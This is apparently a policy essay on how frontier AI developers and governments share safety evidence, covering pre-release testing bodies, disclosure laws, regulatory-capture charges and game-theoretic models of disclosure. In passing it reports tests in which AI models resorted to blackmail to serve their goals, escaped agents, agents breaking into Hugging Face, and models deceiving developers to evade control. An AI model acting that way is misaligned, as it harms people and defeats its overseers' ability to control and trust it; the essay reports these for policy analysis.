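In the United States the main vetted group is a small office in the Commerce Department, known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their models before release, according to NIST's announcement of 5 May 2026, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Officials from other agencies can take part, and some of the testing can take place in classified settings. The centre had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships, which Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* identifies as 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had agreements with five developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The count shows that developers cooperate,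 but not what the testers found or whether anybody acted on the findings.

The agreements are voluntary, and no statute defined the centre's job when it signed them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* observed in July that neither federal officials nor the companies have any legal duty to listen to the centre. The administration put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, apparently only days after the centre had tested the technology. The test results seem to have had little influence in a struggle between senior officials, business leaders and presidential advisers.

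The US centre for AI safety is also very small for the work it does. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, put its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Transformer counted about $15 million for 2026 by including part of a federal loan. The White House removed one director, Collin Burns, four days into the job in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the centre still had no permanent head in November. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, the centre's head of safety since 2024, has moved to an advisory role and now also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

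Money would help with some of this, though it would not oblige anyone to act on the test results. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing that testers can easily earn more in private companies. A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously in June would write the centre into law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million.

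### The block on Britain's institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has more money and more than three times as many staff, but it depends on foreign companies for models to test because Britain has no major developer. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to the institute. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter to Parliament in which the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, said that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He added that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

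Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's 25 September report, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, an unnamed senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make American systems secure before partners received the models, and that it made the request "because they're American companies."

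The security reason has some force, since a model that is good at finding flaws gives an advantage to whoever uses it first. But it supports at most a short delay while American testers do their work, and there are few of them. Transformer found that OpenAI and Anthropic, in their published reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. Keeping models from the institute could easily leave in place flaws that endanger Americans too.

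On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as reversing an American policy. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes Narayan's speech, in which he credited weeks of talks with the US government and the developers, including a gathering that King Charles hosted in Scotland. Narayan said the institute was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not name every model and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, so it is unclear exactly what Britain lost or recovered. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said one had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any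 outcome".

### What companies tell each other

Six companies also share information among themselves through the Frontier Model Forum: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. In its May 2026 brief the Frontier Model Forum complains that people confuse three activities:

| Activity | When it happens | Who tells whom |
|---|---|---|
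| Information sharing | Continually, and mostly before anything goes wrong | Developers, researchers and governments tell each other |
| Incident reporting | After an event that meets set criteria | The developer notifies an authority, usually because a rule requires it |
| Incident response | While the incident is under way | The developer's staff work with whoever can help contain the damage |

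Companies share problems with their peers on trust, and they will share fewer if doing so means they must also report them to a regulator. The forum therefore wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting, and to send most near misses through the voluntary channel. The worry is reasonable, but a company should still have to report an event that meets the reporting criteria, whether or not it has told its rivals. The forum's treatment of near misses is harder to accept, because a government might never hear about agents that a developer caught just in time, and those cases are among the best evidence about loss of control. Kolt and colleagues would have developers report near misses to governments.

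The companies' agreement covers weaknesses in models (such as ways around their safeguards), threats from people who try to steal or tamper with models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only to improve safety and security. The forum had to design the exchange to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which limits what competitors may tell each other. The forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements" from the first year, but its brief gives no examples. The narrow scope probably made the companies more willing to sign. However, the agreement leaves out economic harm and would not clearly require a company to explain how it trains and monitors its models. The researchers Cotra talks to look for that explanation in their rivals' reports.

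### What else secrecy hides

Developers can use a rule meant for withholding dangerous details to withhold embarrassing ones, and outsiders can't tell which kind they are missing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to persuade several colleagues before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals' models. A delay for competitive reasons falls under trade secrets, but none of the four grounds covers a finding that makes a product look unsafe.

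Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished. The reason may be innocent, since writing a paper takes time and many results are too minor to be worth the trouble. Outsiders have no list of the unpublished work, so they can't tell how much of it companies held back to avoid embarrassment. But companies do have a reason to withhold embarrassing results. Anthropic attracted hostile headlines when it published tests in which its model Claude resorted to blackmail. AI Frontiers notes that Anthropic tested 16 leading models and all of them did such things when it served their goals. Anthropic published the finding and took most of the blame for a fault its rivals shared.

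For comparison, *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), by Hauke Sandhaus and colleagues, examines why companies that develop self-driving cars rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes. The twelve employees interviewed, who all work with such data, tended to see safety knowledge as private property that gives their company an edge, rather than as something that ought to be public. Sharing was difficult even inside the companies, because the datasets are expensive to build and teams guard them. Twelve interviews can reveal a motive for withholding data, but they can't measure how common it is or how many crashes it causes.

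Car safety is also an imperfect comparison for AI. Buyers want cars that don't crash, so a manufacturer can make money from knowing how to prevent crashes. An AI company's customers will likewise pay for a model that doesn't delete their files. But they have much less reason to pay extra for a slightly lower risk of a worldwide catastrophe, which would affect them whichever supplier they chose. Companies will therefore probably guard their methods for everyday reliability more closely than their work on catastrophic risk. Unfortunately, the same research often serves both purposes.

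### Tiered access, and who sets the tiers

A compromise is to give each audience a different level of detail. If the four grounds determined the levels, they might look like this:

| Audience | What it would receive | What it would not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Government testers | Unreleased models with safeguards removed, full results, security plans | Very little, if their own security is good |
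| Vetted independent scientists | Test methods, logs, full results, explanations of progress | Weights and working instructions for weapons |
| Other developers | Weaknesses, threats and the safeguards that work | Methods whose main use is to build more capable models |
| The public | Conclusions, the strength of the evidence, and a note of each omission with its reason | Whatever would help an attacker, thief or competitor |

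Much would depend on who fills in the last column. A company will be tempted to call an awkward result dangerous. Governments have their own reasons to withhold information, and the American government has recently withheld a good deal. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers may ask the government to judge whether a model meets a classified threshold for hacking ability. Three national security and financial agencies, including the National Security Agency, set the threshold, and the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. These details come from Budd (2026), a letter in which a Republican senator asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research wherever possible.

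Officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while they carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre did publish the joint assessment of Kimi K3 the following month, but Khanna complains of reports that it no longer publishes its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. That omission is hard to justify on any of the four grounds, because whether a chatbot repeats Communist Party talking points is not a trade secret and wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. The White House had finished its testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. Some of the tests may need to stay secret, but surely not the whole procedure for a voluntary scheme.

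By November the centre had stopped publishing, according to ABC News, and two unnamed former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the administration could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and outsiders would struggle to notice altered findings if the centre published nothing.

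The biosecurity board that considered the flu papers was divided and had no power to enforce its advice. But its members had not written the papers, it gave its reasons in public, and it revised its advice when the evidence changed. A similar board for AI could require each omission to have a stated reason and a review date. An unrepaired software flaw might stay secret for weeks, a training method for a year, and a recipe for a pathogen indefinitely. The board would need to see the withheld material, so developers and governments would have to show it to people they could not overrule.

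## The objection that company-led dialogue serves the companies

Whether a developer publishes its evidence or shows it to a vetted group, it still decides what to measure, what to present and often whom to invite. Some critics therefore distrust any discussion of risk that developers lead. They disagree about whom it would serve, and so they need different evidence to support their charges. Evidence that large companies want to crush small ones, for example, would not show that they are distracting people from surveillance. Some of the charges would hold even if everyone at the companies were sincere.

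### Whom it would serve

The best-known charge is that talk of danger protects large developers from small ones. In October 2025, Jack Clark published the talk in which he urged the public to force companies to share data. David Sacks, then the White House's top AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025).

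*Regulatory capture* occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are supposed to govern. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) credits the theory to the economist George Stigler, who thought that industries generally acquire regulation and design it for their own benefit. Capture is more likely where technology changes quickly and companies know much more than regulators, and both are true of AI.

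Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. Kahn (2026) explains it in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. The charge alleges that Anthropic is using fear to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, and so to get rid of start-ups and open-source rivals. Sacks called the proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the offices that license American drivers, and predicted that developers would have to wait for approval of their models while China ignored any such rule.

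Kahn was not persuaded, arguing that a rule can favour large firms and still be worth having. Restaurants in San Francisco face plenty of rules, and big chains probably cope with them more easily, but the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants and diners are better off with food-safety laws. The comparison understates the risk to competition a little, because developing AI can take billions of dollars, unlike opening a restaurant, and losing a few competitors matters more in a market that has only a handful.

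Other critics link the warnings to the stock market and the elections. In September 2026 the Associated Press asked analysts and former officials what the companies had to gain from their warnings, and the Los Angeles Times ran the analysis as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). Harrison Rolfes, of the financial data company PitchBook, thought the calls for caution were meant to please investors before the companies sold shares to the public, and to prepare for midterm elections that might change the political mood. By presenting themselves as the safest bet, the largest companies could attract money and computing power that smaller competitors need, an advantage Rolfes called "a wall or a moat". Unlike the mechanism Sacks describes, this one would work even if no government passed a law.

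Conrad Stosz, who once led CAISI, the US government's testing centre, noticed that the companies were promising to write their own auditing terms and choose their own evaluators, rather than asking for more oversight from CAISI. Although he now works at Transluce, which tests models and might benefit from these promises, he wondered whether evaluators would be able to investigate thoroughly without losing their independence. Daniel Kokotajlo feared that all the talk would "dissipate and redirect" political will that could have achieved something better.

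Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that existential risk was once again crowding dangers that exist today out of the conversation, and pointed out that AI systems already help armies kill people. The two subjects don't have to compete. Anthropic's threat reports cover surveillance as well as weapons, and an outsider who could read a developer's incident logs would learn about both. Military contracts are harder to cover because neither the company nor its customer is likely to volunteer the details, and a company that sets the agenda will probably leave these contracts off it.

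Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist and co-founder of the software company Databricks, thinks that the dangers are real and that many of the people who run the leading developers are thoughtful. But he objects that a few companies have begun to act as governors of the technology. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he gives the example of an Anthropic policy under which a product could silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski's objection was that the company had "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

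Konwinski proposes a large research commons, funded by governments and philanthropists, where scientists could work at the frontier without joining a company and produce some of the evidence themselves instead of asking for it. But he accepts that a commons could not match the biggest developers' budgets, and he counts on companies to contribute to it, so outsiders would still depend on them to some extent.

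### Consultation after the decision

Inviting people to a discussion can make a decision look more democratic than it was. Researchers call this *participation-washing*. *RelAItionship Building* (2025) describes it as participation that benefits designers at the participants' expense and manufactures consent for decisions made undemocratically. *Power to the People?* (2022) quotes an older expression of the same worry, a French poster from May 1968 that conjugates "to participate", starting with "I participate" and ending with "they profit".

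Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, sort participation by what the participants get out of it. Much of it is unacknowledged work, as when people label photographs to prove to a website that they are human and so improve someone's model. In a consultation, an organisation holds a few workshops and moves on. Long-term partnerships, which the paper calls participation as justice, aim to give the people affected more control, such as a way to seek redress. The paper also describes how cities began to require workshops before approving a project, and some workshops became performances in which the experts ignored what residents had told them. Requiring AI companies to consult the public could have the same result.

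The timing of consultation also matters. Bondre, writing for the AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, describes consultations in which organisers define the problem and choose the technical approach before asking communities about a fixed set of options.

These arguments are mostly conceptual, supported by examples, and they don't measure how often participation-washing happens. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) cites a review of 80 participatory AI projects to support its claim that participants in many of them contribute to a design but do not set the agenda. There is even less evidence from inside the companies. *Going public* (2023), a study of public participation in commercial AI labs, found very little earlier research on the subject.

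Outsiders can still judge a particular consultation by asking what it could have changed. Anthropic's interviews with its users would look much better if the company could name decisions that the answers changed. A discussion of risk analysis before a training run might affect whether the run goes ahead, while the same discussion a week after release would mostly publicize decisions already made.

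### What studies of industry influence have found

Information about lobbying is mostly private, so researchers have tried several indirect ways to study it. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts included congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The interviewer showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI.

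| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Influence on academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Social and intellectual status | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Wei and his co-authors count a policy as captured only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it. By this definition, a company that persuades officials to adopt a good rule has not captured them. Most of the interviewees did not think that American AI policy had been captured, though many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had.

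Most of them feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors, which is Sacks's concern. One of the three doubted that developers were seeking this advantage, because they had not yet commercialised their products successfully. That reason no longer holds, since Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to Kahn's newsletter. Another thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars, and that reason has probably become stronger.

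In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 articles published around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. They found 249 cases. The most common involved either narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" or breaches and disputed readings of existing law. The articles are not a random sample of what companies do, so the counts can't establish how common each tactic is. But like the interviews, the cases mostly describe an industry resisting regulation, which fits poorly with the idea that the industry is frightening governments into regulating. Anthropic, the main target of Sacks's charge, could be an exception.

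Discussions of risk analysis also tend to be technical, which suits the companies. A former congressional staffer told Wei and his team that companies prefer to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with an army about its own statistics. A company can add to this advantage by submitting more technical material than officials can assess, a tactic that scholars call information capture.

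Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared comments of equal length. Universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. Businesses were not reliably more likely than other organisations to cite their own work.

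The comments therefore offer little support for the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with evidence, at least through this channel. Citations are a crude measure of information, and "businesses" here covers far more than frontier developers. Still, the result fits fairly well with the opposite worry, that companies put too little of what they know on the record.

Companies can also influence the academics a regulator might ask for a second opinion. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla (2020) compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. He argues that the money buys a responsible image, affects universities' events and decisions, influences the questions that individual scientists ask, and helps a company find academics who are receptive to its views. Finding receptive academics requires no corruption because, as the same former staffer told Wei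 and his colleagues, industry can support people who already agree with it instead of paying anyone to change their mind. A developer that hosts a discussion of risk could likewise invite people who already agree with it, and its choice of guests might decide the conclusion even if every guest were honest and independent.

Many researchers do not disclose their ties to industry, so it is hard to know how many have them. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found discernible industry ties behind half of the prominent papers it examined, though only one paper in five disclosed any. When the researchers also counted the ties of reviewers and editors, only about one paper in five seemed likely to have been independent of industry throughout. The study covers social media research rather than AI safety, and it does not establish whether industry ties make scientists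 prominent or prominence attracts the ties.

A tie to a company does not prove that a researcher is biased, but readers would want to know about it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) acknowledges that working with a company can give academics data they could not otherwise get, but notes that authors differ over whether to declare such access as a competing interest. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* reports that an article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had for-profit industry affiliations. The five included a vice president at Meta and founders of several AI companies.

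### How a biased expert can mislead without lying

A developer that never says anything false can still be a poor source of information if its interests differ from its listeners'. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel explained why in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), which models an expert advising someone else on a decision.

To apply it to AI, imagine only the company knows how safe its new model is, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The company reports to a regulator, which then decides how much freedom to allow, also from 0 to 1. The regulator wants the freedom to match the safety. The company wants more freedom than that by a fixed amount, called its bias, which the regulator knows. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the freedom allowed and the freedom it wanted. Making a report doesn't add to the company's loss, and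 nobody can check what the company says.

Suppose the bias is 0.1, so a company whose model is at 0.5 would like a freedom of 0.6. If the regulator believed exact figures, the company would report 0.6. The regulator could subtract 0.1 from every report, but then the company would add 0.2, so exact figures become worthless to the regulator.

A vaguer report can survive. Say the company reports only "low" or "high", with a dividing line at x. The regulator responds with the middle of the range, which is x/2 after "low" and (1 + x)/2 after "high". For both reports to be believable, a company exactly on the line must not care which one it sends. Its ideal freedom, x + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the two responses:

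x + 0.1 = (1 + 2x)/4, so x = 0.3.

The regulator allows 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A company at 0.2 would like 0.3, so it would like to exaggerate slightly. But it can exaggerate only by saying "high", and 0.65 is further from 0.3 than 0.15 is, so it truthfully says "low".

For a bias of b, the line falls at 1/2 − 2b. When b is 0.25, the line is at zero and no believable division is left. The table shows that smaller biases allow more messages. Its last column gives the regulator's average squared error as a share of what it would be if the company said nothing.

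| Bias | Most messages the company can credibly send | Dividing lines | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | Six, closer together at the low end | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.25 or more | 1, which tells the regulator nothing | None | 100% |

With a bias of 0.1, the company truthfully says "high" whether its model is at 0.31 or 0.99, so the regulator can't tell a barely acceptable model from an excellent one. The regulator's resulting mistakes hurt the company too, and on average the company would do better if it could commit itself to reporting the exact figure. Even a selfish company therefore has a reason to let outsiders check its claims.

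The objection applies whichever way a company is biased. If Sacks is right that Anthropic wants stricter rules than the public should want, its warnings lose their value for the same reason a less cautious company's reassurances do.

The model's most important omission is evidence that the listener can check. In 1981 two other economists, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, separately studied sellers who can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Under those conditions, the company with the safest AI model proves how safe it is. The regulator then assumes that any silent company has a less safe model, so the company with the next safest proves its figure too, and so on until only the company with the least safe one has a reason to stay silent. Companies therefore have to reveal what they know even if they are biased.

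For this to happen, the regulator has to know that the company holds the evidence and has no innocent reason to withhold it. Neither condition reliably holds in AI. A developer may truthfully say that it never ran a test, or that the results would help an attacker. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its cuts to METR's report. Requiring developers to list their tests and explain each omission would help, because an unexplained omission would then count against them.

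Crawford and Sobel also assumed one expert, one conversation and a bias whose size the listener knows. Real regulators have the advantage that they hear from several developers with conflicting interests and can compare this year's claims with last year's. But they don't know how biased each developer is, and the critics disagree about whether Anthropic exaggerates the danger or plays it down.

### The companies' replies, and how to test them

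Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing". He explains in The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* that Anthropic backed SB 53, California's transparency law, because Congress had not acted, and that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem". He compared the disclosures to food and medicine labels. Kahn reports that Amodei replied to the August version of the charge by saying Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. When the Associated Press asked, Anthropic said it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had just paused training of its most advanced models.

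In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) drew on long experience of corporate spin and judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agrees that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried but thinks the company benefits by making the danger look like a problem that AI developers can solve. If Shapira is right, proving that the employees are sincere would do little to answer the objection.

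Having a motive to make a claim does not make the claim false, and the critics have motives too. Sacks has spent years investing in technology companies. A page on the forum LessWrong uses the term *reverse regulatory capture* for the tactic of alleging regulatory capture in order to defeat regulation, and Wei and his co-authors questioned the sincerity of some business figures who make the accusation. Excluding AI developers from the discussion would still leave other interested parties. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, media companies, universities and much of the healthcare industry. These groups might also try to capture a regulator.

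A company that is sincerely worried about AI should be more willing to support rules that bind itself than one seeking an advantage. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53 in public, while OpenAI said after the law had passed that it could "live with it". If the law were designed to help the largest developers, more of them would probably have supported it. However, a company can gain from a rule it already satisfies. One of Wei's interviewees suggested that large companies like to turn their existing practices into law, which requires little change from them and forces competitors to catch up. Anthropic already published much of what a law like SB 53 would require, so its support is only modest evidence of good faith. Support for a duty to disclose something that Anthropic now withholds would be much stronger evidence.

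Size thresholds are a stronger reply to Sacks. Amodei says that many of the rules Anthropic has favoured exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. A start-up below the thresholds would have nothing to comply with. But the exemption would no longer help a start-up that grew large enough to challenge the leading companies, and rules for powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, could still hurt the companies that release them. Amodei says he wants to leave room for such models, but whether the rules did so would depend heavily on their wording.

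The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI were warning about AI's dangers years before the companies announced, in early June 2026, that they had filed preliminary papers to sell shares. Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, whose author opposes a slowdown, notes that Amodei and Sam Altman signed a declaration about the risk of extinction in 2023. That July, Amodei told senators that within two or three years AI might help people to build biological weapons, according to CNN's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announce industry group to promote safe AI* (2023). Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up* quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who said that the companies' talk of a slowdown seemed like "pre-IPO marketing". A share sale in 2026 can't explain the 2023 warnings. It might explain why the companies became louder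 this year, but so might the summer's incidents with escaped agents.

The day after Amodei's testimony, the two companies joined Google and Microsoft in launching the Frontier Model Forum. CNN observed that developers were agreeing on voluntary safeguards just as lawmakers in Europe and America were preparing binding ones. A company might do that because it hoped to head off legislation or because it thought legislation would take too long.

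A company's private behaviour would be a better test of its support for regulation than its public statements. Wei and his colleagues write that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Records of the changes each company asked officials to make to a bill would help to identify these companies.

Outsiders can already see how much control a company tries to keep over its own examination. A developer worried about catastrophe can justify keeping dangerous details secret, but has no comparable reason to pick the examiners, set their questions or decide which critics may attend. Stosz's observation that the companies want to choose their own evaluators is therefore harder to answer than the arguments about their sincerity. The companies could answer it by letting someone else appoint the evaluators.

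## The case for disclosure required by law

Much of what outsiders know about frontier AI comes from companies that chose to share it, and those companies can stop. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider, and Anthropic cut the central evidence from METR's report. Even people who think developers are honest can support a legal duty to disclose if they believe a developer is most likely to withdraw outsiders' access when it has bad news, which is when outsiders most need the evidence.

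### Why some developers stay silent

Grossman and Milgrom's result suggests that no legal duty is necessary, because companies that can prove their claims at no cost will disclose even bad news. In *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia found that when disclosure is expensive, only companies with good enough news disclose. The rest keep quiet, because outsiders can't tell whether a silent company is hiding something terrible or just saving money.

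To apply this to AI, suppose every developer has a safety score between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. A developer can prove its score, but doing so has costs, such as lawyers' time, lost trade secrets or a greater risk of lawsuits. If it discloses, outsiders trust it as much as its score deserves. If it stays silent, they trust it as much as the average silent developer deserves. Each developer wants the most trust after subtracting the cost.

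Say the cost is 10, and developers with scores below t stay silent. Their average score is t/2, so outsiders trust each of them that much. A developer exactly at t must do equally well either way:

t − 10 = t/2, so t = 20.

A developer at 15 would get only 5 if it disclosed, so it stays silent and gets 10. A developer at 40 discloses, because 30 is better than 10. If the cost rises to 30, the same calculation gives t = 60, and most developers stay silent. The table's last column gives outsiders' average squared error as a share of what it would be if nobody disclosed.

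| Cost of disclosure | Who stays silent | Trust in each silent developer | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody, apart from a developer at exactly 0 | 0 | None |
| 10 | Developers below 20 | 10 | 0.8% |
| 30 | Developers below 60 | 30 | 22% |
| 50 or more | Everyone | 50 | 100% |

An error of 0.8% may understate the problem, because it counts a mistake about a fairly safe developer as heavily as a mistake about a reckless one. If most of the danger comes from developers who score below 20, outsiders are missing the scores they need most. At a cost of 30, they can't distinguish a developer that scores 5 from one that scores 55.

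A law can change this by fining developers that stay silent. With an expected fine of f, the dividing line for a cost of c falls to 2(c − f). If the cost is 30 and the expected fine is 20, developers below 20 still stay silent, and everyone discloses only when the expected fine reaches 30. The expected fine is the amount multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so a large penalty that nobody enforces has little effect.

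Making proof cheaper also increases disclosure. Cutting the cost from 30 to 10 has the same effect on who discloses as the fine of 20, and it saves money for developers who were already disclosing. Standard tests, agreed rules on redaction and protection from lawsuits over honest reports could all lower the cost. A mandate, by contrast, makes the silent developers pay for proof too. In the model, that spending is wasted unless somebody uses the scores to make better decisions, because average trust stays at 50 and one developer can gain only what others lose.

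The model also assumes that every developer has a score to report, so a law has to require developers to run the tests and publish their scores.

### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually known as SB 53, covers anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Its main duties apply to large developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

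A large developer must publish a framework describing how it sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, protects unreleased weights and manages risks from models it uses in-house. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. *Catastrophic risk* means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading control. The definition excludes job losses and falls in share prices.

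Officials receive some information that the public doesn't. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public-records law.

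The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shares much of California's wording, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Developers also need the state's agreement to change their schedule for reporting on internal use. A private company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. This could matter a good deal, because the office could specify what a useful summary has to contain.

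Illinois has gone further by requiring audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance and internal controls, and must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

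The European Union's AI Act covers more companies. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data and keep technical documentation that regulators can demand. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer can show that it complies by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and publish summaries when this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

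| Law | Start | Who must report | What officials receive | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | January 2026 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties for those above $500 million in revenue | Summaries of risk from internal use; incidents within 15 days | Frameworks; summaries of risk assessments at release; yearly totals of incidents |
| RAISE Act, New York | January 2027 | As in California | Summaries of risk from internal use; incidents within 72 hours; owners' names | As in California |
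| SB 315, Illinois | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | As in California | Incidents within 72 hours; redacted audit reports | Frameworks; summaries of risk assessments; redacted audit reports |
| AI Act and code of practice, EU | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models, with most duties for those with systemic risk | Technical documentation on request; frameworks and model reports; serious incidents | Summaries of training data; some summaries of frameworks and model reports |

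The American definition of a critical safety incident is narrower than it sounds. Stolen weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury. The only other incidents a developer must report are harm from a catastrophic risk and a model deceiving the developer to get around its controls. Such deception counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

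OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test in July 2026, and apparently nobody was hurt. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that SB 53 did not require a report. The company wrote up the attack anyway, but a reporting rule should clearly cover one of the most important AI incidents so far. The European code is better on this point because its signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days.

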